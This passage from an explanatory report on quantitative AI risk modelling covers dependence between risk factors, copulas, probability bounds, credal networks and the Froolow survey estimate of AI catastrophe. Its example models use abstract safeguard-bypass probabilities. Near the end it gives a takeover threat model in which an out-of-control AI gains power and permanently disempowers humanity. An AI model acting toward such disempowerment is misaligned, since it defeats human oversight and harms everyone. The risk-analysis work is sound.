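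Another error can arise before the simulation starts. Analysts of large fault trees discard combinations of failures whose frequency is below some cut-off, such as once in a billion years. If multiplying the factors as if they were independent gives a frequency of 0.5 in a billion years, but the true mean is 2.7 times as high, the analyst discards a combination that belongs in the model, and drawing shared values later in the simulation does not restore it.

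### Chains of steps and alternative routes

Many models of AI misuse multiply the success probabilities of the steps in an attack. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) ask experts for the probability of each step given that the previous step succeeded. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) does the same for the stages of a biological attack. These conditional probabilities account for causes that the steps share. For example, if attackers who complete the first step tend to be skilled, and so are more likely to complete the second, the probability for the second step already includes the effect of their skill.

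Conditional probabilities do not account for shared unknowns. In the earlier example of a five-step attack, each step had an independent Beta(2, 8) success probability, and the mean chance of completing all five was 0.00032. If the steps all have the same unknown probability, the mean is 0.0030, more than nine times as high. This is an extreme case, but some sharing is likely. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that biological design tools and automated laboratories may turn physical barriers into informational ones, which AI can more easily help with. Uncertainty about AI capability would then affect several stages at once.

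Dependence can also lower the risk. If an attacker has two alternative routes through a stage, each with a 0.5 chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 0.75 if the routes are independent, but only 0.5 if the same attackers succeed on both. Murray and colleagues use the independent formula for alternative techniques, which overstates the attacker's chances if the techniques depend on the same skill. Assuming independence can therefore understate or overstate the risk, depending on how the model combines its factors.

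### A correlation in the three-factor model

In the three-factor model, uncertainty about AI capability could link success probability and damage. If AI systems turn out to be more useful to attackers than expected, both factors will probably be higher than their medians. Suppose their logarithms have a correlation of 0.5. The log variance of the yearly loss was 2.69, and the correlation adds twice the product of the correlation and the two log standard deviations:

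2.69 + 2 × 0.5 × 1.0 × 1.2 = 3.89

The median loss is still $2 million, but the mean rises from $7.7 million to $14 million because high success probabilities now tend to coincide with high damage.

| Correlation between log success and log damage | Mean loss ($ million) | 95th percentile ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4.2 | 15 |
| 0 | 7.7 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 51 |
| 1 | 25 | 82 |

The correlation can also be negative. If the analyst doesn't know whether attackers will choose valuable, well-defended targets or easy ones, high damage goes with a low chance of success. At a correlation of −0.5, a safeguard that costs $5 million a year and prevents the whole loss would no longer pay for itself on average.

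The correlation also complicates attribution, since the extra 1.2 in the log variance belongs to success and damage jointly.

### Adding a shared parent

The most direct remedy is to add the shared influence to the network as a node. In the three-factor model, the analyst can add AI capability as a parent of success probability and damage. If capability accounts for half the variance of each factor's logarithm, the correlation between the logarithms is 0.5 and the mean loss is again $14 million. The analyst can now also see how the mean loss varies with capability. It is $0.9 million if capability is one standard deviation below its median, $4.2 million at the median, and $20 million if capability is one standard deviation above. Evidence about capability, such as a test result, updates the estimates of both factors. A correlation coefficient gives the same overall mean but doesn't provide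 a node for entering that evidence.

The parent may not account for everything the factors share. An NRC report on earthquakes treats the joint probability that similar components fail as the fundamental question. Even when the analyst knows how strong an earthquake was, two identical pumps on the same floor may be more likely to fail together than if their failures were independent.

The same issue arises in the cybercrime models of Murray and colleagues, where the parent is a score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI capability. They note that conditioning on the score helps capture the dependence between steps. But nobody knows exactly how well the score predicts success in real attacks, and an error in that relationship could shift the estimates for many steps in the same direction. Sampling all factors from one expert at a time preserves some of this shared uncertainty.

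In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues also use language models as simulated experts and tell them in the prompt that AI capabilities generally correlate across domains. This helps the models extrapolate from a benchmark to an attack step it doesn't test, but a wrong assumption about the correlation could bias many estimates at once.

### Copulas and rank correlation

Sometimes the analyst expects two factors to move together but cannot name a suitable parent. A copula is a function that describes the dependence between factors separately from the distribution of each one. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) applies copulas to chains of events that AI may change. The basis is Sklar's theorem, which states that any joint distribution F can be written in terms of the separate distributions F₁ to Fₙ and a copula C:

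F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

The simplest choice is the Gaussian copula. To simulate success probability and damage with it, the analyst repeats three steps:

1. Draw two values from bell curves with a correlation of 0.5.
2. Convert each value to its percentile on its bell curve.
3. Take the success probability and the damage at those percentiles of their own distributions.

With lognormal factors, this procedure reproduces the $14 million mean. It also works with a Beta distribution for success. If AI changes one step of an attack, the analyst can replace that step's distribution and keep the copula, or change the copula if the dependence has changed too.

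Copulas with the same correlation can give very different chances that both factors are extreme. If the success probability is in the top 1% of its distribution, the chance that damage is also in its top 1% is 1% under independence and about 13% under a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5. For the top 0.1%, the Gaussian figure is about 5%, and it continues to fall toward zero for more extreme values. Under a t copula with the same correlation and three degrees of freedom, the chance approaches 31% instead. The Gumbel copula links high values more strongly than low ones, and the Clayton copula does the reverse.

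Choosing between copulas takes data on extreme events, which are scarce. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which models the costs of software companies that sell AI services, considers failures that affect many customers at once, such as an update that makes a model worse. It describes copula methods as mature, but there are no loss data from AI catastrophes for estimating how strongly extreme losses occur together. The only substitute it identifies is data from comparable events, such as cloud outages and attacks on software suppliers. A copula can make an assumption about extremes explicit, but that assumption may be little more than a guess.

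Analysts often set the strength of the dependence using rank correlation, which compares the order of the values instead of their sizes. This is an advantage when factors are skewed. In the three-factor model, a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of success probability and damage corresponds to an ordinary correlation of only 0.35 between the factors themselves, because a few very large values dominate the calculation. The rank correlation is 0.48 whether or not the analyst takes logarithms.

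Experts may find it easier to answer a question about chances, such as "If the success probability is above its median, how likely is damage to be above its median too?" Under a Gaussian copula, an answer of one half means independence, and an answer of two thirds implies a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms. The answer does not determine which copula to use, because it contains no information about the extremes.

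### Bounds for unknown dependence

An analyst who knows nothing about the dependence can still calculate limits. Two events that each have a probability of 0.1 occur together with a probability between 0 and 0.1. The lower limit applies if they never coincide, and the upper limit if they always do. Independence gives 0.01. In general, for events A and B:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

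If the analyst is confident that neither event makes the other less likely, the lower limit rises to the value under independence, so the range becomes 0.01 to 0.1.

These bounds are wide for rare events and narrower for likely ones. If two steps each succeed with probability 0.9, the probability that both succeed is between 0.8 and 0.9, whatever the dependence between them. An analyst can therefore worry less about correlation between steps that almost always succeed.

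For the three-factor model, the mean loss lies between $2 million and about $77 million, however the factors depend on one another. The mean reaches the upper limit if all three factors rise and fall together perfectly. The lower limit is the point estimate, which the mean can equal only if the factors offset each other exactly. The range is too wide for most decisions, but it shows that the point estimate is the most optimistic mean these distributions allow.

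### Does dependence favour smaller models?

Most current AI risk models assume that their parameters are independent. Jackson and colleagues, whose paper on AI risk modelling drew on a workshop with 22 experts, consider this rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malware, for instance, is probably also good at helping it evade detection. They point out that the number of parameter pairs, n(n − 1)/2, grows quadratically, so five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45. They regard the effort of modelling these correlations well as a strong practical argument for models with few parameters. They add that including the correlations may defeat its own purpose by introducing new uncertain quantities.

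If a model assumes that the steps of an attack are independent, splitting the attack into more steps can make its estimate worse, even if the estimate for each step is good. Suppose the model multiplies several lognormal factors, each with a log standard deviation of 0.3, and ignores a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of every pair. Each pair adds 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045 to the logarithm of the true mean. With five factors there are 10 pairs, so the true mean is e^0.45, or about 1.6, times the model's estimate. With ten factors there are 45 pairs, and the true mean is about 7.6 times the estimate.

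However, the analyst needs fewer estimates than there are pairs when the dependence has few sources. If one unknown capability drives ten parameters, the analyst can estimate how strongly each parameter responds to it, which takes ten numbers instead of 45 correlations. This also avoids inconsistent correlations. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. Experts who estimate 45 correlations one at a time could easily break such constraints.

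Some pairs also matter much more than others. In the three-factor model, a correlation of 0.5 between success and damage adds 1.2 to the log variance, while the same correlation between attempts and success adds only 0.5. An analyst with little time can start with the factors with the widest distributions.

Whether an uncertain correlation is worth including depends on whether the analyst knows its sign. Suppose the correlation between log success and log damage is equally likely to be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The mean loss is then $12.7 million, far above the $7.7 million under independence, so even a vague estimate is an improvement. If the correlation is equally likely to be −0.5, 0 or 0.5, the mean is $8.6 million. Assuming independence then causes little error in the mean, and the workshop's objection is reasonable.

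Merging factors to make a model smaller does not necessarily remove the dependence between them. An analyst could merge success probability and damage into one factor, the expected loss per attempt, with a median of $20,000. This works well if records of past attempts exist, because they already reflect any correlation. Without records, an expert has to combine the two factors mentally. If the correlation is 0.5, the two-thirds range should be about $3,000 to $135,000, but an expert who assumes independence would give about $4,200 to $95,000. Assuming independence causes the same error in the larger model, where it is easier to find.

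Removing a shared cause, such as the flood in the two-pump model, can be even worse. So parsimony is a better reason to avoid splitting steps more finely than to leave out nodes that represent shared causes.

Jackson and colleagues also recommend comparing several models, because models that give different estimates of a risk may still lead to the same choice of intervention. An analyst can do this by running the three-factor model with correlations of 0 and 0.5. In both versions, a safeguard that halves the number of attempts prevents more loss than one that cuts damage by a third. But halving the attempts saves an average of $3.8 million a year when the correlation is 0 and $7 million when it is 0.5, so the decision to buy a safeguard that costs $5 million a year depends on the correlation.

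## Using ranges when a probability distribution cannot be justified

An analyst with little evidence about a system's safeguards may be willing to say that the probability of a bypass lies between 0.1 and 0.3, but not that it follows a particular distribution, such as a Beta distribution. Imprecise probability is the general name for methods that calculate with such ranges or with sets of distributions. These methods produce a range for the result, without indicating which values inside it are more likely.

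### The objection to precise distributions, and the Bayesian reply

The objection to choosing a distribution anyway is that it assumes knowledge nobody has. Suppose an analyst knows only that attacks happen between 1 and 100 times a year. If every rate in that range is equally likely, the chance of a rate above 10 is 91%. But the same knowledge can be stated as an average gap between attacks of 0.01 to 1 year. If every gap in that range is equally likely, the chance of a rate above 10 is only 9%. Nothing in the evidence favours one description over the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) credits a general form of this argument to Chandler. Using the set of all distributions over the range avoids the problem, because the set is the same under both descriptions.

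Bayesians usually reply that any choice implies some weighting of the possibilities. Suppose harm in the safeguard example would cost $10 million, and an extra safeguard costing $1 million would prevent it. A decision-maker who wants to minimize average cost acts as if the probability of harm were at least 10% if they buy the safeguard, and at most 10% if they decline it. Bayesians would rather state the probability so that others can dispute it.

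Defenders of ranges answer that being undecided differs from being indifferent. If the price of the safeguard fell by a dollar, an indifferent buyer would accept it, but an undecided buyer might remain undecided. Bayesians can also point out that precise probabilities do reflect the amount of evidence, since new evidence changes a well-supported probability less. This reply works when the distribution comes from counts, but not when its shape is a guess.

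### Probability boxes

A probability box, or p-box, describes a quantity by two cumulative curves, which give the lowest and highest probability that the quantity is at or below each value x. The box includes any distribution whose cumulative curve stays between them. In the three-factor model, an analyst might be confident about the spread of the success probability but know only that its median is between 0.005 and 0.02. The edges of the box are then the lognormal curves with that spread and those two medians.

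To carry boxes through a model, the analyst can cut each box into slices of equal probability, each covering an interval of values, and then use interval arithmetic to combine every slice of one factor with every slice of another. The resulting intervals, each with its share of the probability, form a box for the result. This procedure assumes that the factors are independent. If their dependence is unknown, the analyst has to use dependence bounds, which widen the box.

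In the three-factor model, the loss rises with the success probability, so the edges of the input box directly give the edges of the output box. The median yearly loss is between $1 million and $4 million, the mean is between $3.8 million and $15 million, and the chance of a loss above $30 million is between 2% and 11%. A safeguard that costs $5 million a year and prevents the whole loss pays for itself on average at the upper edge but not at the lower edge. A two-loop simulation would weight the possible curves by drawing the median from a distribution, whereas the box keeps only the outermost curves.

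### Credal networks

A credal network is a Bayesian network in which each row of a conditional probability table can be any distribution in a set, called a credal set. *Towards Privacy-Aware Bayesian Networks* (2025) defines a credal set as closed and convex, which means it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. For a two-state node, the set is a range of probabilities for one of the states. If the analyst specifies the sets separately, the choice in one row does not restrict the choice in another. Each way of choosing one distribution per row gives an ordinary Bayesian network, and the credal network represents all of these networks.

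The ranges can come from experts or from data. One method for data is the imprecise Dirichlet model, which starts from every Beta or Dirichlet prior whose parameters add up to a fixed number s. If an event happens n times in N trials, its probability lies between n/(N + s) and (n + s)/(N + s). With s = 2, the earlier record of one bypass in eight attempts gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for a, the probability of a bypass. The 38 cases where the safeguards held and no harm occurred give 0 to 0.05 for c. For b, the probability of harm after a bypass, suppose there is less evidence than before, with harm in one of three bypasses, which gives 0.2 to 0.6.

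Because the probability of harm, ab + (1 − a)c, is linear in each parameter, its lowest and highest values occur where every parameter is at one end of its range. The same holds for the probability of a bypass given harm, because a ratio of two linear functions either rises or falls throughout as one parameter changes. The analyst only has to check eight combinations:

| a | b | c | P(harm) | P(bypass given harm) |
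|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.065 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.215 | 0.84 |

The probability of harm is between 0.02 and 0.215. If harm occurs, the probability that someone bypassed the safeguards is between about 0.31 and 1.

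Interval arithmetic gives wider bounds than these if the numerator and denominator are bounded separately. Dividing the lowest probability of a bypass followed by harm (0.02) by the highest probability of harm (0.215) gives a lower limit of 0.09 for the probability of a bypass given harm, instead of 0.31. This limit is too low because no single network in the set has both values.

### Why evidence can widen a range

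Before the incident, the range for a bypass was 0.2 wide. Afterwards it is 0.69 wide, although the analyst has learned something. The reason is that the answer now depends on b and c as well as on a:

odds of a bypass after harm = odds before × b/c

The ratio b/c can be as low as 4, and it is infinite if c is zero. Even if the analyst knew that a was exactly 0.2, observing harm would give a range of 0.5 to 1, and observing no harm would give 0.09 to 0.17. The evidence is still informative, because the lowest value after observing harm, 0.31, is slightly above the highest value before the observation, 0.3.

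In an extreme case called dilation, the new range contains the old one whatever the analyst learns. The philosopher Roger White gives the example of a fair coin and a claim about which you know nothing. Someone paints over both sides of the coin so that you can't tell which is heads, then writes the claim on one side and its negation on the other, with whichever is true on the heads side. The coin lands with the claim facing up. It has landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so your probability for heads widens from exactly one half to the whole range from 0 to 1. The same would happen if the negation faced up.

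White considers this a defect of imprecise probability, since anyone who can foresee the wider range should apparently adopt it at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds by comparing the set of probabilities to a committee. Each member has a precise probability for the claim and updates correctly, and they end up disagreeing about heads because they already disagreed about the claim. This is a reasonable defence of the updating, but dilation still matters in practice because it weakens the guarantee, which holds for precise probabilities, that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

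Ranges can also fail to narrow as data arrive. If the analyst allows every probability from 0 to 1 for a hypothesis, its odds run from zero to infinity, and multiplying them by a finite likelihood ratio leaves that range unchanged. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that many imprecise probabilities do not have this problem. The imprecise Dirichlet model is one model that avoids it. With no data, its range for the next event is also 0 to 1, but each of its priors carries the weight of only s observations. After ten bypasses in 80 attempts, the range has narrowed to between 0.12 and 0.15.

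### Belief functions

Belief functions, from Dempster–Shafer theory, let an analyst assign probability to a set of states without dividing it among them. A range of 0.1 to 0.3 for the probability of a bypass becomes three "masses": 0.1 on a bypass, 0.7 on the safeguards holding, and 0.2 on "either". The belief in an event is the sum of the masses that imply it, which is 0.1 for a bypass. Its plausibility is the sum of the masses compatible with it, which is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

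An evidential network passes these masses from node to node, using tables with an extra row and column for "either":

| Safeguards | Harm | No harm | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassed | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Hold | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Either | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The last row has to cover both of the others, so it allows any probability of harm from 0 to 0.6. The results are

belief in harm = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.02

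plausibility of harm = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.215

These bounds are the same as the credal network's. Rohmer describes a study of a terrorist attack on a chemical plant in which the two methods also gave matching results when propagating uncertainty. The study found evidential networks easier to use because they run on existing Bayesian network software and experts can assign weight directly to "either".

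The two methods can disagree after an observation. Dempster's rule, the theory's original rule for updating, treats all the mass compatible with harm as certain to produce harm. In the safeguard example, it gives a range of 0.28 to 0.84 for the probability of a bypass, compared with 0.31 to 1 for the credal network. The upper limit of 0.84 is too low if c might be zero, because a bypass would then be certain given harm. Dempster's rule is therefore unreliable here for bounding a probability.

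### The cost of exact bounds

Checking every combination of endpoints becomes impractical as the number of ranges grows. Three ranges have eight combinations, but 30 have about a billion, and each combination requires solving a Bayesian network.

Computing exact bounds takes only polynomial time if the network is a polytree and every node has two states. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (2013) proves that the problem becomes NP-hard, even for trees, once nodes can have three states. For networks in general, deciding whether a probability exceeds a threshold is PP-complete for Bayesian networks and NP^PP-complete for credal networks (Cozman and Mauá, *On the Complexity of Propositional and Relational Credal Networks*). Roughly speaking, the Bayesian problem is as hard as summing over all combinations of states, and the credal problem adds a search over combinations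 of table entries, each of which requires such a sum.

An analyst can reduce the computation needed by using ranges only where they matter. *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (2012) considers networks of two-state variables whose loops contain only exact probabilities and whose parts connect in a polytree. Computing bounds for these networks is about as hard as solving an ordinary Bayesian network of the same shape. Approximation is another option, but a search that checks only some combinations can miss the worst one and return a range that is too narrow, which is dangerous in a safety assessment.

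### When the bounds are too wide to act on

If harm costs $10 million, the expected loss in the safeguard example is between $0.2 million and $2.15 million. A decision-maker who wants to minimize average cost should buy complete protection if it costs less than $0.2 million and refuse it if it costs more than $2.15 million. Between those prices, the bounds alone do not determine the choice, so the decision-maker needs more evidence, a weighting of the possibilities, or a rule such as planning for the worst case, which is as pessimistic as the "plausible upper bounds" of Paté-Cornell's level 2. The Bayesian reply is strongest in this price range, but no weighting is needed outside it.

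Two options can have overlapping ranges even though one is clearly better. If a measure halves the probability of a bypass, the probability of harm is between 0.01 and 0.13, which overlaps with the original range of 0.02 to 0.215. But b is always larger than c, so the measure always reduces the probability of harm. The reduction is a(b − c)/2, which is between 0.75 and 9 percentage points. Analysts should calculate the range of the difference between two options instead of comparing their separate ranges.

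Considering decisions one at a time can also mislead. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. The expected value of each bet is anywhere from −$10 to $15, so a cautious person might refuse both, but accepting both guarantees a gain of $5. Elga concluded that probabilities should be precise, though he later acknowledged that some decision rules for ranges forbid refusing both bets. Similarly, two safeguards that work under opposite conditions may each look doubtful alone but be worth buying together.

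### Order-of-magnitude bands for AI risk

The closest approach in AI practice uses coarse bands instead of exact probabilities. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, offer a framework and a spreadsheet tool for developers, evaluators and regulators. They argue that assessors cannot justify exact probabilities for unprecedented events, and that coarse bands reduce false precision. They cite probability bounds analysis, which uses p-boxes, as a precedent.

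Assessors place each scenario in one of nine likelihood levels and one of six severity levels. Likelihood levels 1 to 8 each cover a factor of ten, and level 8, the highest, covers likelihoods of 1 in 10 or more. The severity levels range from at least one death to at least 500 million deaths. A table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

Assessors estimate a scenario's likelihood by breaking it into steps and combining their conditional probabilities. In a simple case, they multiply the probability that a capability exists by the probability that someone misuses it and the probability that harm follows. Wisakanto and colleagues give no rule for carrying the width of the bands through this product, and they leave error bars and uncertainty propagation protocols for future research.

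If three steps are all at likelihood level 7, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the product of their probabilities is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, which covers levels 3, 4 and 5. An assessor who records only one of these levels reports a tenfold range when the inputs justify only a thousandfold one. For a harm of severity level 3, which means at least 700 deaths, the risk level could be 2, 3 or 4.

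Level 4 is the natural choice because it is in the middle. If each probability is equally likely to be anywhere in its band on a logarithmic scale, and the steps are independent, level 4 is correct two-thirds of the time. With five such steps, the middle level is correct 55% of the time. But these figures assume a distribution within each band, which using bands was supposed to make unnecessary. If the steps share an unknown, such as AI capability, their probabilities will tend to be high or low in their bands together, and the middle level will be correct less often.

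The probability of a long pathway can also fall between 1 in a trillion and 1 in 100 million, where the scale has no level. For a globally catastrophic harm, the risk level is 6 just above this gap and 0 below it, so the rating depends heavily on how scenarios inside the gap are treated.

The framework's summary shows the highest risk level among the scenarios so that minor scenarios do not dilute serious ones, but this maximum doesn't show how risks add up. Ten independent scenarios with a probability of 1 in 2,000 each are all at likelihood level 5, but the chance that at least one happens is about 1 in 200, which is level 6. A separate matrix counts the scenarios at each combination of likelihood and severity, so a careful reader can spot such clusters.

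Assessors could keep the width of the bands by multiplying the lower ends together and the upper ends together. In the three-step example, they would report "levels 3 to 5" instead of level 4. If levels 3 and 5 require different responses, the assessors need better evidence about at least one step.

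## What a distribution tells a decision-maker that a single number does not

A decision-maker choosing between paying for a safeguard and bearing a loss needs only the mean of the loss distribution if the aim is to keep the average cost low. Two risks with the same mean then justify the same spending, even if one is a steady small loss and the other a rare disaster.

Comparing options by their average loss is sensible when losing $10 million is ten times as bad as losing $1 million. A large organisation with many unrelated risks, each small compared with its budget, is close to that position, because good and bad surprises tend to offset each other. Someone who gives extra weight to large losses can score each outcome by how bad it would be and compare the average scores, which still gives one number per option.

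However, the analyst needs the distribution to calculate these averages, and different decision-makers need different averages. Some questions also cannot be answered with the mean.

### Mean and median

In the three-factor model, the point estimate of a $2 million loss rules out a $5 million safeguard, but the mean loss of $7.7 million justifies it. There is a 71% chance that the long-run yearly loss is below $5 million, in which case the safeguard costs more than it saves and will look like a mistake afterwards. Buying it is still better on average, because the other 29% includes losses large enough to outweigh those cases.

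The point estimate is the median loss, so it is a fair guess at the loss. It is a poor basis for a budget, though, because it does not show how far the loss might exceed that figure.

The mean depends heavily on the tail. The 16% of outcomes above $10 million account for about three quarters of the mean, and the 0.9% above $100 million account for 23% of it. If the loss could never exceed $100 million, perhaps because the assets at risk are worth no more than that, the mean would fall to $6.8 million. Analysts usually know least about the tail, and someone who receives only the mean cannot tell how much of it comes from there.

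### The chance of passing a limit

A company with $20 million in reserves will want to know how likely it is to lose more than that. This is an exceedance probability, which the analyst can read off a risk curve. In the three-factor model, the yearly loss has a 16% chance of exceeding $10 million and an 8% chance of exceeding $20 million.

Random variation from year to year adds little to these long-run figures. If every successful attack does the same damage, the probability of losing more than $10 million in a given year is about 17%.

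The mean is a poor guide to the probability of exceeding a given threshold. The table compares the three-factor model with a narrower lognormal distribution that has the same mean of $7.7 million but a log standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1.64.

| Yearly loss above | Three-factor model | Narrower distribution |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 16% | 22% |
| $30 million | 5% | 0.15% |
| $100 million | 0.9% | less than 1 in 10 million |

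More uncertainty lowers the chance of exceeding a limit just above the mean and raises the chance of exceeding one far above it. The more uncertain of two risks is therefore not always the more dangerous.

Exceedance probabilities can also distinguish mitigations with similar mean losses. Halving the number of attempts reduces the mean loss to $3.8 million but leaves an 8% chance of losing more than $10 million. A shutdown procedure that caps the yearly loss at $10 million reduces the mean to $3.6 million and removes that chance. A company that could not survive a loss above $10 million should therefore prefer the shutdown procedure.

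### Taking the same risk many times

Suppose a company plans to use an AI system 100 times, and each use independently has a 1% chance of causing harm. The chance of getting through all 100 uses without harm is 0.99 to the power 100, or 37%. Now suppose the company doesn't know the risk per use, which is equally likely to be 0% or 2%. The mean is still 1%, but the chance of no harm is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.57

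| Over 100 uses | Risk of exactly 1% | Risk of 0% or 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of harms | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no harm | 37% | 57% |
| Chance of three or more | 8% | 16% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.3% | 2.5% |

Because every use shares the same unknown risk, the uncertainty makes both zero harms and several harms more likely. The uncertain system therefore has better prospects if the first harm would end the project, and worse prospects if the company can absorb one or two harms but not five.

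The distribution of yearly loss in the three-factor model describes uncertainty about one long-run figure that stays the same from year to year, so any error in estimating it is repeated every year and does not average out. The total loss over ten years therefore has a standard deviation of $280 million, compared with about $89 million if each year's loss were an independent draw from the distribution. An organisation that uses the mean because it expects its losses to average out should check that they don't all depend on the same unknown.

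The spread also shows whether new evidence could change the estimate. If the company is sure that the risk is 1%, 100 uses without harm do not change its estimate. If it thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 2%, the same record raises the probability of 0% from 50% to 88% and lowers the mean risk of the next use from 1% to 0.23%.

Learning more about a risk before deployment can raise the expected return. Suppose a company plans 100 uses, each use earns $12,000, and each harm costs $1 million. At a mean risk of 1% per use, the company would earn $200,000 on average after subtracting the cost of harms. If a test could reveal whether the risk is 0% or 2%, the company would go ahead only at 0%, and the average would rise to $600,000. Value-of-information methods apply this reasoning to each uncertain factor in a network.

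### An empty galaxy

The Fermi paradox in astronomy is a well-known case of repeated exposure. The galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars, so even a small chance of intelligent life at each one suggests that there should be many civilisations, yet astronomers have found none. Discussions of the paradox often use the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, N, by multiplying seven factors, from the rate of star formation to the lifetime of a civilisation.

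Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, attribute the paradox to the use of point estimates. In their simplest example, the chance of intelligent life at a star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. If every factor is at its mean of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Drawing each factor at random from its range instead left 21% of simulated galaxies empty.

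The factors are independent, so the mean number of civilisations is still 100. But the median is only about nine, and a few low factors together can easily bring the number below one. All the stars share the same unknown factors, just as the 100 uses of the AI system share the same unknown risk.

Sandberg and colleagues collected published estimates of each factor in the Drake equation, which gives N, the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy. They picked one estimate per factor at random, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The mean of N was 53 million and the median was 100, but 30% of the results were below one. Distributions based on their own reading of the science gave a mean of 27 million, a median of 0.32, and a 52% chance that N is below one. In both cases, someone who saw only the mean would expect many civilizations.

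The second set of results depends heavily on one judgement about the rate at which life begins on a suitable planet. Sandberg and colleagues give this rate a lognormal distribution with a median of one event per planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, which alone puts a 42% probability on rates below one event per ten billion planets. They defend the width on the grounds that so little is known about the chemistry. They find that N still has a 41% chance of being below one when every other factor takes its most optimistic published value. But a reader who thinks science has narrowed the rate to a few orders of magnitude can reject the conclusion without disputing the method.

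### The dispute over a 1.6% risk of AI catastrophe

In 2022 *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by a health economist who writes as Froolow, applied the same method to AI. It was an entry in a contest that the Future Fund, a philanthropy, held to test its views on AI. The Fund put the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 15% if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. It gave 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to change its strategy.

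Froolow started from a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which a catastrophe happens only if every step in a series happens. In an online survey, 42 people interested in AI risk gave a probability for each step, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
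| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately directs the AI to cause a catastrophe | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AI receives inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |

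Froolow then drew one respondent's answer for each step at random, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3%, while about 5% of them were 50% or higher. Low results are common because a single low answer makes the product small, however high the others are. Froolow concluded that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%, and gave 1.6% as the best single estimate.

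The first conclusion is about the median, so it doesn't contradict the Future Fund. A distribution with a median below 3% can easily have a mean of 15%, and the three-factor model has a similar gap between its median and mean.

The 1.6% is harder to defend. Froolow calculated it as a geometric mean of odds, converting each result to odds, p/(1 − p), averaging the logarithms of the odds, and converting the answer back to a probability. The ordinary mean of the same results was 9.7%. Readers of the essay objected that the ordinary mean is the right basis for a bet, and a version of one of their examples shows why. Suppose a bet wins $80 if two coins both land heads and loses $20 otherwise. The first coin is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with both equally likely. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, which averages 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds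 gives 9%. Someone who trusted the 9% would turn down the bet, although it gains $5 on average.

Froolow describes the 5,000 results as worlds we might live in, each with its own level of risk. If so, the probability of a catastrophe is their ordinary mean, even if the geometric mean has a good record for pooling several people's forecasts, as its defenders reply.

Multiplying the ordinary means of the survey answers gives 9.7%, the same as the simulation's mean, because Froolow drew the answers independently and the mean of a product of independent variables is the product of their means. The simulation itself therefore did not lower the mean. The table's 18.7% is higher because its averages are also geometric means of odds, which for these answers are mostly higher than the ordinary means.

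Another objection is that drawing each step's answer independently can lower the mean. If one respondent gives 10% for every step and another gives 99%, their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Mixing their answers at random reduces the mean to 2.6%, because most of the mixtures contain several low answers. Froolow acknowledged that correlation between the steps was the essay's main weakness, and reported that keeping each respondent's answers together raises the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3% and the ordinary mean from 9.7% to about 17%. The ordinary mean is then slightly above the Future Fund's estimate, so the survey gives no reason to bet on a lower risk than the Fund did.

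Froolow cared more about the distribution than about the 1.6%, and recommended that funders spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. Discussion of the essay compared this to buying a house that a bad electrician may have wired. The yearly chance of fire is 50% if he did and 1% if he did not, so the owner should find out who did the work instead of planning for an average risk.

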